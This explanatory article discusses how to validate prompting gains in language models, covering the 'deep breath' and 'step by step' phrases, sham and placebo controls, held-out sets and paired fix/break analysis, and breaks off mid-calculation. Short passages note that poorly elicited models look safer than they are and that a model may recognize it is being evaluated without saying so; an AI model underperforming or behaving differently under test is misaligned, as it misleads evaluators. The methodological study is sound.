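# Must a prompting gain be explained before it is trusted? Mechanism and controlled testing in the evaluation of language models

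## What does it mean to explain a prompting gain, and what does it mean to validate one?

A prompting technique is a repeatable way of wording the input to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, so that the model performs better. In one well-known example from 2023, a Google model scored 80.2% on a test of school mathematics when given the phrase "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," and 34.0% with no such phrase. An automated search had found the phrase by trying many candidates and keeping those that scored well, but this process did not show why it worked. People who evaluate language models often have to decide how far to rely on gains that nobody can explain.

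A language model estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. It picks one token, which is a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to continue. To measure a model, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. A prompting gain is the difference between the model's score with a prompting technique and its score without the technique, called the baseline.

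*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two-model search that produced the "deep breath" phrase. An "optimizer" model received a list of earlier phrases with their scores, sorted from worst to best, together with three sample problems and a request for a new phrase that would score higher. A "scorer" model, Google's PaLM 2-L, then tried each new phrase on about 260 training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Each step produced up to eight phrases, and the best twenty so far went back into the list. The "deep breath" phrase appeared at step 107. Yang and colleagues then tested the phrases the search had found on the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set.

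| Phrase at the start of the answer | PaLM 2-L on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4% |
| (no phrase) | 34.0% |

These figures are dated, since later models solve nearly all of GSM8K, but the pattern is still instructive. "Break this down." shares almost no words with the best phrase, yet scores only about four problems lower out of 1,319, while a close variant of "Let's think step by step" scores 22 points below the original. The phrase's position also matters. PaLM 2-L was not trained to follow instructions, and the phrase came at the start of the model's own answer, so the model simply continued from there.

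The older phrase, "Let's think step by step", comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. The proposed explanation, which the "deep breath" phrase lacked, was that the phrase leads the model to write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before its final answer.

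Rewording a prompt is one form of elicitation, which is any work after training that brings out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists others: giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or using a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated steps. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities need these methods because a poorly elicited model appears safer than it is. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. It also describes the work as "part science, part craft", with methods that carry over poorly from one model or task to another.

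### Three claims in one number

A reported gain can imply three things: that the score rose in this test, that the stated ingredient caused the rise, and that the score will also rise on other models and tasks. Readers easily infer all three from a single figure, but each needs its own evidence.

The claim about the score is the most modest. Testing it takes enough questions to rule out luck, and those questions must have played no part in choosing the prompt (a held-out set). Yang and colleagues kept their training and test problems apart, but their table lists the phrase with the highest test score for each pair of models, which somewhat overstates the winner's accuracy. This selection could easily account for the four problems that separate the winner from "Break this down," but it is unlikely to account for all of the 8.4-point lead, about 111 problems, over "Let's think step by step."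 On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of other reasoning tasks, accuracy was often 5 to 20% higher on the training problems than on the test problems, a sign that the search had partly fitted its phrases to the problems it used.

Even this modest claim depends on the baseline. Kojima and colleagues tested their phrase on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps of inference, using two different wordings to extract the final answer. The phrase raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other, "The answer is". Guessing would score far above 12.7% on yes-or-no questions, so that baseline probably reflects answers in an unusable form more than wrong ones.

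Testing the claim about the ingredient requires a comparison that changes the ingredient and as little else as possible. Comparing "Take a deep breath…" with an empty prompt doesn't do this, because the two differ in length, tone, grammar and much else. Kojima and colleagues ran a better early control by comparing different added phrases. On MultiArith, "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5% and a remark about a good restaurant nearby scored 17.5%, no better than adding nothing. Extra text alone therefore did not produce the gain for that model and benchmark. Yet the single word "First," scored 77.3%, within two points of "Let's think step by step", so it is hard to credit the words "think" or "step" with the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had already complained that papers in the field fail to identify the sources of their gains, for instance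 by crediting a new design for an improvement that came from more careful tuning of settings. Crediting the breath in "Take a deep breath" may be a small case of the same error. The breath is the memorable part of the phrase, but a high score for the whole phrase is not evidence that this part contributed to it.

Only tests on new models and tasks can support the claim that a prompting gain transfers. Yang and colleagues tested the "deep breath" phrase on two more mathematics benchmarks with PaLM 2-L. It again beat "Let's think step by step", scoring 95.3% against 85.7% on MultiArith and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA. These tests used new problems but kept the same model and subject. Changing the model is a harder test. "Let's think step by step" added 37.8 points to the empty baseline on PaLM 2-L, but 7.6 on text-bison, a related Google model trained to follow instructions.

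Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the whole search on five other models, each serving as both optimizer and scorer. The prompts it found beat "Let's think step by step" on Gemini-Pro and LLaMa-2-7b, but lost to it on Mistral 7B and the two larger LLaMa-2 models. For both the smallest and the largest LLaMa-2 model, the search settled on the same odd phrase, "The correlation is present". This phrase scored higher than "Let's think step by step" on the smallest model (29.8% against 24.3%) but much lower on the largest (28.0% against 39.4%).

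Zhang and colleagues repeated the search but did not retest the "deep breath" phrase, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an instruction to take a deep breath was the most reliable of the framings it compared, even on recall and logic tasks. This is some evidence for transfer, but a forum post is a weak source, and instructing a model differs from opening its answer with a phrase. Repeat experiments on seven models in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* support the claim in its title, which is a reason for caution about the whole class of techniques.

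### Three depths of explanation

The question "Why does it work?" can be about the text, the computation that the text permits, or what happens inside the model. An answer at one of these levels may be correct while the question remains open at the others. All the explanations of the "deep breath" phrase that follow are hypotheses.

At the level of the text, an explanation identifies the feature of the prompt that produces the gain. Perhaps "step-by-step" produces it and "take a deep breath" adds nothing. But another phrase in the table ends in "step by step" and scored only 49.4%, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. The gain may instead depend on the phrase being a command, or on its avoiding "Let's" and "together". An evaluator could find out by running the two halves of the sentence separately, then replacing the breath with some other preliminary, such as sharpening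 a pencil. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) studied this kind of question for the older phrase. They scored the importance of individual words in seven common prompts across four models, and found that importance varied considerably with the type of task. In similar work on worked examples, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that even examples with invalid reasoning preserved 80 to 90% of the performance.

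In a computational explanation, a prompt improves answers by leading the model to do more calculation. A standard language model performs a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate results before the answer therefore gives it more calculation, and it can use those results in later steps. On this hypothesis, the "deep breath" phrase works because text that begins this way tends to continue with worked steps, and the mention of breathing is incidental. This would also explain why "Break this down" works. An evaluator can test the hypothesis by forcing the model to answer immediately after the phrase, which should remove most of the gain.

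The deepest kind of explanation concerns the model's internal representations, the patterns of numerical activity that carry information from the prompt to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies these representations, and *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) defines it as mapping inputs through internal states to outputs, rather than relying solely on correlations between inputs and outputs. One such hypothesis might be that the phrase moves PaLM 2-L into an internal state that its training associated with patient, careful solutions, perhaps because human tutors write that way. This is speculation, and testing it would require locating the state, producing it without the phrase, and checking whether the score still rises.

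*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2025) reports an experiment of this design on chain of thought. Using a method that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, the researchers transplanted a small set of features from runs in which the model reasoned on GSM8K problems into runs in which it did not. The transplant raised the probability of the answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but had no reliable effect in a model with 70 million. Such experiments require access to a model's internals, which Google has not released for PaLM 2-L. Outsiders can therefore test hypotheses about the wording of a prompt on many more models than they can test hypotheses about representations.

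Explanation and validation overlap at the shallowest of these levels. An evaluator who changes the word "breath" in the prompt to "pencil" and finds the same score has run a controlled test of that ingredient and also learned something about which part of the text matters. Any real disagreement over whether a gain needs explaining is therefore about the deeper levels, the computation and the representations.

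### Two standards for trusting a gain

Machine-learning researchers had a version of this disagreement before prompting became common. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, and Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in the acceptance speech. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but that researchers understand very poorly. Rahimi and Recht added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they did not intend the word as an insult and were concerned about the growing gap between the field's practical successes and its understanding of its own techniques.

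Applied to prompts, this concern leads to a strict standard, that no gain should be trusted until it is explained. One argument for the standard is that a test covers only the models and questions in it, while people who rely on the result apply it to next year's model or to a task that no benchmark contains, and they need a reason to expect the gain to carry over. Knowing why a technique works can help predict which changes of model or task will destroy the effect. Without that knowledge an evaluator has only past results, and nobody could have predicted the loss on the large LLaMa-2 model from the score of "The correlation is present" on the small one. Another argument is that a controlled test rules out only the rival causes that somebody thought to control for. People also commonly demand explanations from human experts. As *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London,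 2019) describes this demand, an expert should be able to justify a recommendation by showing how it rests on the causal relationships in the field.

London sympathizes with the opposing standard, which is to trust whatever survives a controlled test. London notes that clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. *The Allure of Simplicity*, an essay in the philosophy of science, calls this reasoning an argument from consistency, which holds that if we can trust other medical interventions on evidence that they work, we should hold machine-learning systems to the same evidential standards and no higher ones. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to Rahimi, LeCun argued from history that working devices have almost always come before the theory of them. A rule against unexplained gains would have meant discarding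 the "deep breath" phrase and losing an accurate picture of how well PaLM 2-L could do arithmetic.

Defenders of testing can also point out that plausible explanations are easy to produce. *Sticks and Stones*, a study of emotional wording on five frontier models of 2026, starts from two opposing published accounts. In one, praise makes a model sycophantic and therefore less accurate; in the other, threats degrade its performance as stress would. Both sound reasonable before anyone has run a trial, and a properly controlled comparison is informative whichever is correct. Evaluators can also address much of the worry about transfer by rerunning the test on each new model, which costs far less for a prompt than for a drug.

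This second standard, however, is only as good as its controls. A drug trial compares the drug with a pill that lacks the active compound, whereas Yang and colleagues compared the "deep breath" phrase with other phrases and with no phrase. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of prompts for writing code, recommends testing every such prompt by default against a sham prompt, inert text of the same length, which is closer to the drug trial's placebo.

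## What can serve as a placebo for a language model?

In a placebo-controlled drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, a pill that looks the same. Patients on the placebo often improve too, so the researchers credit the drug only with the improvement beyond theirs. This comparison rules out at least four other explanations. Patients may feel better because they expect to. Many illnesses pass without treatment. People tend to join a trial when their symptoms are at their worst, so their symptoms will probably be milder at the next measurement whatever they take (regression to the mean). Finally, a doctor who knows which patients received the drug may rate their progress more generously, so trials usually keep both doctors and patients from knowing (blinding).

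Only some of these explanations apply to a test of a prompt, and an evaluator who uses the word "placebo" needs to know which ones the control prompt must rule out.

### Recovery, regression and biased scoring

Natural recovery has the weakest counterpart in language models. A model's parameters stay fixed between questions, and each question normally starts with an empty context, so a model that fails a problem does not get better at it over time. However, a company may change the model behind a product name between the baseline run and the run with the new prompt, and a model that makes repeated attempts may succeed by trying again. Running both prompts in the same period, with the same number of attempts, controls for both.

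Regression to the mean does carry over to language models wherever an evaluator selects cases before measuring them. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a model may get a question wrong once and right the next time with the same prompt. If an evaluator collects a model's failures and tries a new prompt on them, some of the apparent repairs would have happened with the old prompt too. To guard against this, Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, used the original prompt to rerun 1,200 questions that a model had answered wrongly, and kept only the repeated failures. Only ten questions dropped out, but the model always chose its most probable token, and more would probably have dropped out with random sampling.

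Assessment can be biased even when a program checks answers against a key, because the program has to find the answer in the model's text. A prompt that changes the format of answers can change the score without changing what the model got right. The problem is worse when another model does the judging. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, asked models which of two Reddit comments had changed the mind of the person who started the discussion. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right comment 82% of the time when it came second and 31% of the time when it came first. A judge like this would favor whichever prompt's output was listed second. Evaluators can shuffle the order and hide from the judge which prompt produced which answer, so this part of a trial's blinding is easy to apply to language models.

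### Expectation and a tool that does nothing

A model cannot be blinded the way a patient taking a pill can, because the prompt is the treatment and the model has to read it. It is also unclear whether a model can have anything like an expectation. In the closest experiment so far, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gave four models a tool that was described as bringing relief but did nothing.

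The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason, so no run could succeed. With every action, the model also had to rate its own "aversiveness" on a scale from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as output and does not claim that the models feel anything. In half of the main runs, the models had a second tool whose description recommended it for "elevated processing strain" and promised a return to a neutral state. Calling it returned a message that the reset was complete, but the task remained impossible. In the other half, the second tool had a plain technical description and reported that the system was running normally.

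After the relief tool, the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. After the neutral tool they fell much less.

| Model | Change after relief tool | Change after neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The difference between the two tools could easily be chance for GPT-5.1, whose ratings started low and had little room to fall. It is borderline for Grok 4 and clearer for the other two models.

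Regression to the mean is a serious rival explanation, because the models decided when to call a tool and may have done so when their ratings peaked. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to call the neutral tool. This answer is incomplete, because only the relief tool's description invited use at moments of strain. Comparing whole runs avoids this problem, because the experimenter decided which tool each run contained. Grok 4's average rating rose by 2.78 points from the early to the late part of a run when the neutral tool was available, and by 1.26 points when the relief tool was available. The difference was in the same direction for all four models, though it was small for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

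Several results resemble a placebo response. When Szeider kept the tool's soothing description but made its reply neutral, ratings fell as much as before, so the description mattered at least as much as the reply. In another set of runs, he instructed the models to treat soothing language as cosmetic and to rate only their progress on the task, which is a little like telling a patient that the pill is made of sugar. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

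Szeider offers two readings and concludes that the data cannot distinguish between them. Perhaps nothing relevant changed inside the models, and they produced ratings that fit a story about relief. Or perhaps the description changed the models' internal processing and the ratings tracked that change, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. The first reading requires only that language models continue a text in a way that fits it, which they are known to do, so it seems the safer assumption until someone looks inside the models.

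Either way, the experiment concerns what models report about themselves. It gives no evidence that a hopeful description improves performance, because no improvement was possible on the task. Its practical lesson is therefore limited to tests whose outcome is a model's own statement, such as its confidence in an answer. In those tests, the control prompt should include the same promise as the technique. Some techniques, such as telling a model that it is a world-class mathematician, are little more than a promise. For those, a response to suggestion would be the effect that users claim, so a control prompt with the same promise would include most of the treatment being tested.

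### Controls in order of strictness

No single control removes every rival explanation, so evaluators can choose from several controls. The table shows examples for the phrase "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", on the assumption that its claimed active ingredient is the request to work in steps. The model has to answer the question "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left?" Except in the second row, the sample text goes next to that question.

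| Control | Sample text | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | (the question alone) | None; this gives the total gain |
| Meaning-preserving paraphrase | "A baker bakes 24 rolls and sells 9 of them. How many remain?" | Any change of wording moves the score |
| Length-matched neutral text | "The library on the second floor is open from nine until five." | A longer prompt moves the score |
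| Sham technique of the same form | "Roll up your sleeves and give this problem a warm welcome." | Any confident command moves the score |
| Equal compute or attempts | "Write 100 words about the weather, then answer." | More writing or more tries move the score |
| Technique minus its active ingredient | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem this afternoon." | Some other part of the phrase moves the score |

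In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue for using a paraphrase as the placebo (the lead author is a different Yang from the "deep breath" search). They studied counterfactual prompting, in which a researcher changes one fact in a prompt and attributes any change in the output to that fact. They object that such an edit always changes both the fact and the words that express it, so the researcher cannot credit the fact without knowing how much the output changes when only the words change.

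Their main example uses 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed the answer of a model with 8 billion parameters on 14.9% of the questions. Rewording one sentence without altering its meaning changed the answer on 14.1%, a difference well within chance. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and on 6.0% after rewording, a small difference that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. The effect of rewording therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent gender bias in the small model and most, though probably not all, of it in the large one.

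Yang and colleagues then returned to an earlier study of medical advice. MedPerturb had reported that models react to a patient's gender and writing style. Only five of 120 comparisons with a paraphrase showed a reliable effect, and all five came from giving the smaller model exaggerated, colorful language. The method can detect large effects. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?" and swapped the gender, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. But the MedPerturb comparison had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could easily have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too demanding.

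A paraphrase used as a control should change about as much text as the technique does. When paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, a model changed 6% of its answers to one of the medical questions, and when they altered 60%, it changed 14%. The order of strictness in the table also holds only for well-made controls. As an alternative baseline, Yang and colleagues placed the irrelevant sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" at the start of each description. Compared with this baseline, colorful language changed the large model's answers to one question in an extra 10% of cases. Compared with a paraphrase that altered as many tokens as the colorful language did, the excess was 2%, which chance could explain. The irrelevant sentence was a weak control because it was much shorter than the edits it was supposed to match.

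These figures count all changed answers, whereas a prompting gain is a change in the share of correct answers. A paraphrase can change 14% of a model's answers without changing its score, if as many answers become right as become wrong. Paraphrases are therefore most useful in testing a technique for showing how much the score varies with wording. An evaluator can run the plain prompt in ten wordings and check whether the technique scores clearly above all of them.

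The clearest use of length-matched text comes from work on retrieved evidence. Many systems look up documents and paste passages from them into the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Du took questions that a system had answered wrongly and tried two repairs: adding a passage that the answer depended on, and deleting passages that did not help. Adding a passage lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens and deleting passages shortened it by about 451, so either repair might have worked through length alone. For the controls, Du replaced the missing evidence with the same number of passages from unrelated questions, and replaced the deleted passages with other material of equal length. Prompt lengths then differed by less than 0.2 tokens on average. Real evidence still repaired 22 percentage points more failures than the unrelated passages did, and removing the unhelpful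 passages gave a gain of 10 points.

This is good evidence that matching can work, although it comes from a single author and from models of at most 8 billion parameters. Passages supplied as evidence are an easy case, because Du could use a second model to check that each sham passage did not support the answer. There is no comparable check on whether a phrase like "Roll up your sleeves" is neutral.

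A control for compute matters most for techniques that make a model write more or answer several times. The sample in the table has the model write text that cannot help with the problem, similar to the filler tokens researchers have used to study chain of thought. For a technique that combines several answers, the control should get the same number of attempts.

Labruna and colleagues built a control of this kind for their test with Reddit comments. In their technique, a model analyzes a comment six times, each time for one persuasion strategy, such as distraction or an attack on someone's reputation. After each analysis the model gives a score from 1 to 10, and the comment with the higher average wins. In the control, the model also wrote six analyses and gave six scores. The control prompts were at least as long as the originals but were only about persuasiveness in general. On 807 pairs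 of comments, the strategy prompts did better than the control prompts with all four models in the comparison, by 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points.

The last control in the table, the technique minus its active ingredient, is the strictest because it keeps everything except the part in dispute. It also depends most on a clear claim about which part causes the gain. An evaluator who thinks the instruction to take a deep breath causes it would have to remove that instruction and keep the one to work step by step.

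### Dividing a gain in two

With a sham prompt in the test, an evaluator can split the total gain:

total gain = nonspecific effect + specific effect

The nonspecific effect is the score with the sham minus the score with no instruction. The specific effect is the score with the technique minus the score with the sham. The two add up to the total effect because the sham's score cancels out.

The split between specific and placebo effects depends heavily on the choice of sham. In Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic results, "Let's think step by step" has a total gain of 61.0 points. Its specific effect is 63.2 points with "Abrakadabra!" as the sham, but only 1.4 points with "First,". Both calculations are correct, but "Abrakadabra!" tests whether any added text would do, while "First," tests whether the particular wording matters. If the claim is that the phrase gets the model to write out its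 working, "First," is a poor sham because it probably does the same.

Nonspecific effects can be negative too. Labruna and colleagues also used a plain prompt, which showed the model the original post and one comment and asked for a single score. The figures for the simplest form of their strategy technique, without the classifier they trained on top of it, divide as follows.

| Model | Plain prompt | Generic control | Strategy prompts | Nonspecific effect | Specific effect | Total gain |
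|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.48% | 57.50% | 60.72% | −1.98 | +3.22 | +1.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.48% | 57.62% | 62.83% | −1.86 | +5.21 | +3.35 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 61.96% | 60.60% | 60.72% | −1.36 | +0.12 | −1.24 |
| Gemini-2 | 60.84% | 58.36% | 61.83% | −2.48 | +3.47 | +0.99 |

The generic control did worse than the plain prompt with every model, so the specific effect is larger than the total gain. Knowledge of persuasion strategies may help, with part of its benefit offsetting the harm from a cumbersome procedure. Or perhaps the long generic prompts were bad prompts, and the technique beat them as a drug might beat a pill that makes patients slightly ill. The scores fit either account. They are also uncertain, since Labruna and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and an accuracy of about 60% on 807 pairs has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points.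 For deciding only whether to use the technique, the relevant figure is the total gain, which is modest for three models and negative for the fourth.

Although the sum always holds as arithmetic, it can mislead as a description, because it suggests that the ingredient would contribute the same amount in any prompt. Suppose that a plain prompt scores 40%, the surrounding wording alone scores 45%, the ingredient alone scores 50%, and the two together score 70%. The ingredient then adds 25 points inside the wording and only 10 without it. To detect this, an evaluator needs all four scores and calculates the interaction:

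interaction = both − wording alone − ingredient alone + neither

The interaction here is 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15 points. If it were zero, the ingredient would add the same amount with or without the wording, and the specific effect could be attributed to the ingredient alone. A ceiling on the score can also produce an interaction, because when a sham already brings a model to 95%, an ingredient can add at most five points.

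Du tested all four combinations of two repairs, adding evidence and deleting passages, on 600 questions the model had failed. In 89 cases the model needed both repairs to answer correctly, and in 25 cases either repair was enough. The interaction formula counts each case of the first kind as +1 and each of the second as −1, so they partly cancel. Including a few cases in which one repair undid the other, the average interaction was about 6 points. A smaller rerun with some randomness in the model's answers also gave an estimate of about 6 points, but the margin of error included zero. Interactions in individual questions were thus much more common than the average suggests, and an evaluator who saw only a small average could wrongly conclude that the two repairs work independently.

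### Irrelevant text that raises the score

All these controls assume that a sham does little by itself. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that have a large effect. They had one language model write instructions with no visible connection to the task, on subjects such as sealed chambers, silent rites and night watches. A filter rejected any prompt that contained a forbidden word, such as "number", "calculate" or "proof" for mathematics problems. The researchers tried 24 of these prompts on a target model, kept the best five, had the first model rewrite them into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on questions that the search had not used.

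For the largest of the four target models (27 billion parameters), the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks. The best of seven standard techniques averaged 60.1%, and PromptWizard, a program that optimizes prompts for a given task, reached 68.0%. For the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a point of the best competitor without beating it.

These prompts were not as irrelevant as their subject matter suggests. Each one also told the model to answer the question directly and finish in a set format. The instructions for writing them encouraged hidden influences on how the model answered, such as restraint, a steady narrowing of attention and a single final utterance. The main comparison also lacks a run with no instruction, so we can't tell how much the prompts added to the plain question. The 27-billion-parameter model scored only between 47% and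 83% on grade-school mathematics with the standard techniques, which is low for a model of its size. Some of those techniques may have lost points because answers were cut off or in the wrong format.

Another experiment by Batorski and colleagues supports this suspicion. They replaced most of each prompt with gibberish, such as random symbols and unpronounceable clusters of consonants, and kept only a little English about answering directly and in the right format. After a similar search, the largest model scored 55.2% with the gibberish prompts and 54.4% with the readable ones on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The chambers and rites in the readable prompts may therefore have added nothing to accuracy. They did help when the researchers searched for prompts that would make the model always choose option A, where the readable prompts succeeded 99.7% of the time and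 the gibberish prompts 56.7%.

The parts of a spurious prompt also interacted. Batorski and colleagues added the parts of one such prompt in sequence for their smallest model. Two of the parts lowered the score when added, but the complete prompt, which included both, scored highest. An evaluator who had tested those two parts in isolation might have classed them as harmless or harmful and been wrong about their role in the full prompt.

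A prompt that is neutral in one test may not be neutral in another. Batorski and colleagues found prompts that helped one model, OLMo-3-7B, but most of the benefit disappeared when they tried those prompts on other models and benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% with a prompt found for that subject and 14.2% with one found for medical questions, probably partly because the medical prompt asked for the letter of an option as the answer. Similarly, "Abrakadabra!" did not help a model in 2022, but it might still affect a model in 2026.

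If a search through fewer than a hundred irrelevant prompts can find one that rivals the standard techniques, an evaluator who chooses the sham after seeing the scores can obtain almost any specific effect, since the technique looks better against a weaker sham. The evaluator should fix the sham, and the claim it is meant to isolate, before running the test. It is safer still to write several shams in advance and report the technique's lead over each, because no text is guaranteed to be inert and the differences among the shams give some idea of how far from inert they are.

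## How is a controlled test of a prompt designed and analysed?

Besides choosing the sham, an evaluator decides which questions to use, how often to ask each one, and what to do with answers that the scoring program can't read. Any of these choices can bias the test in the technique's favor, even unintentionally, so careful evaluators make as many of them as they can before they see the scores.

In the following example, an evaluator has 2,000 mathematics problems and suspects that a model does better when told to check its work. The scores are invented, but an evaluator would do the same calculations with real ones.

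| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Solve the problem, then give your answer. |
| Technique | Solve the problem, check it by a second method, then give your answer. |
| Sham | Solve the problem, describe it in a second paragraph, then give your answer. |

### Before the first run

The evaluator first writes down a claim that specifies the model, the outcome and the comparison, such as "on problems of this kind, an instruction to check raises this model's accuracy by more than an instruction to write something else." "Checking helps" is too vague to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* document of July 2026, advises evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

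The evaluator also chooses the smallest gain that matters. In the example this is 3 percentage points, because checking makes the answers longer and more expensive, and a smaller gain wouldn't be worth the cost. This threshold determines how many problems the test needs. It also lets the evaluator recognize a negative result, since no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough test can show that it is below 3 points.

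The evaluator next writes the sham. The one in the table matches the technique in form and word count, and it also makes the model write something extra before answering. If the evaluator tries 20 wordings of the checking instruction and keeps the best, but writes only one sham, the technique may score higher because of the search rather than the checking. A fair comparison gives both the same number of tries on the same problems.

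### Separate problems for searching and testing

Anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score will overrate it, because part of its lead is luck on those particular questions. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, and that any two of them disagree on 20% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. On 100 questions, the gap between two such prompts has a standard deviation of √(0.20 ÷ 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. That gap combines the luck of two prompts, so the luck of each has a standard deviation of 4.5 ÷ √2, or about 3.2 points. The highest of 20 random draws is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will look about 6 points better than the average one. With 500 questions, this selection bias is still 2.6 points.

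A held-out set removes this bias. The International Network describes the failure to use one as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading what the model writes;
- a tuning set of 70 to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
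- an evaluation set of 20 to 30%, for the final measurement only.

The evaluator in the example follows this advice by setting aside 500 of the 2,000 problems and using the other 1,500 to choose the final wording of the technique and the sham. If the evaluator dislikes the result on the 500, changes the wording and tests on them again, they become tuning problems and the bias returns.

### Running the three prompts

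For each problem, the evaluator should run the three prompts close together and in random order, in case the model changes during the test. Every run should use the same settings, the same provider and a fresh context. The International Network warns that different providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores its parameters at lower precision (quantization). The Network accepts that evaluators may adapt prompts to each model to see its best performance, but it wants everything else held constant when they compare prompts.

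Answers also vary from one run to the next, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. One reason is that providers process requests in batches. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem with either prompt. If it answers once with each, one answer will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the prompts are equally good. Asking for several answers to each problem reduces this noise. The evaluator can measure this noise by running the sham twice and counting the problems on which the two runs differ.

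Answers from all three prompts should be scored the same way. When a person or another model is the judge, it is safest to show only the final answer, because wording such as "checking by a second method" reveals which prompt was used even if the prompt itself is hidden. The International Network recommends comparing a model judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. That sample should include answers from every prompt, since a judge can be accurate overall and still be lenient toward answers that look carefully checked.

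Some answers will be refusals, and others will be in a form the scoring program can't read. Leaving them out can reverse a result. Suppose that 50 of the baseline's 500 answers were of this kind and none of the technique's were. A baseline with 300 right answers would then score 300 out of 450, or 67%, instead of 60%, and it would beat a technique that scored 66% on all 500. The usual solution is to count such answers as wrong. This rewards a prompt that only tidies up the format, so the evaluator should also report the number of unreadable answers and refusals for each prompt, and have someone read the unreadable ones without knowing where they came from. (Evaluators of dangerous capabilities go further and sort failures by whether more elicitation could repair them.)

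The evaluator should also look for signs that the model recognized the test, since a sham can be an odd request and may suggest to the model that it is being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report when a model mentions being evaluated, and cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If the model mentioned being evaluated much more often with the sham than with the technique, the two prompts would differ in more than the instruction to check.

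### Counting fixes and breaks

In the example, the model answers each of the 500 held-out problems once with each prompt. It gets 300 right with the baseline, 320 with the sham and 330 with the technique.

The simplest analysis treats the scores as if each prompt had been tested on different problems. The technique's 6-point gain over the baseline then has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. But all the prompts were tested on the same problems, and a problem that the model solved with both prompts, or with neither, gives no information about which prompt is better. A paired analysis uses only the problems where the two prompts led to different results. With the technique, the model solved 70 problems that it got wrong with the baseline, and got 40 wrong that it had solved with the baseline.

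If the technique made no difference, each of these 110 problems would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 110 tosses of a coin. The test statistic compares the actual imbalance with the imbalance that coin tosses would typically produce:

z = (fixes − breaks) ÷ √(fixes + breaks) = (70 − 40) ÷ √110 ≈ 2.9

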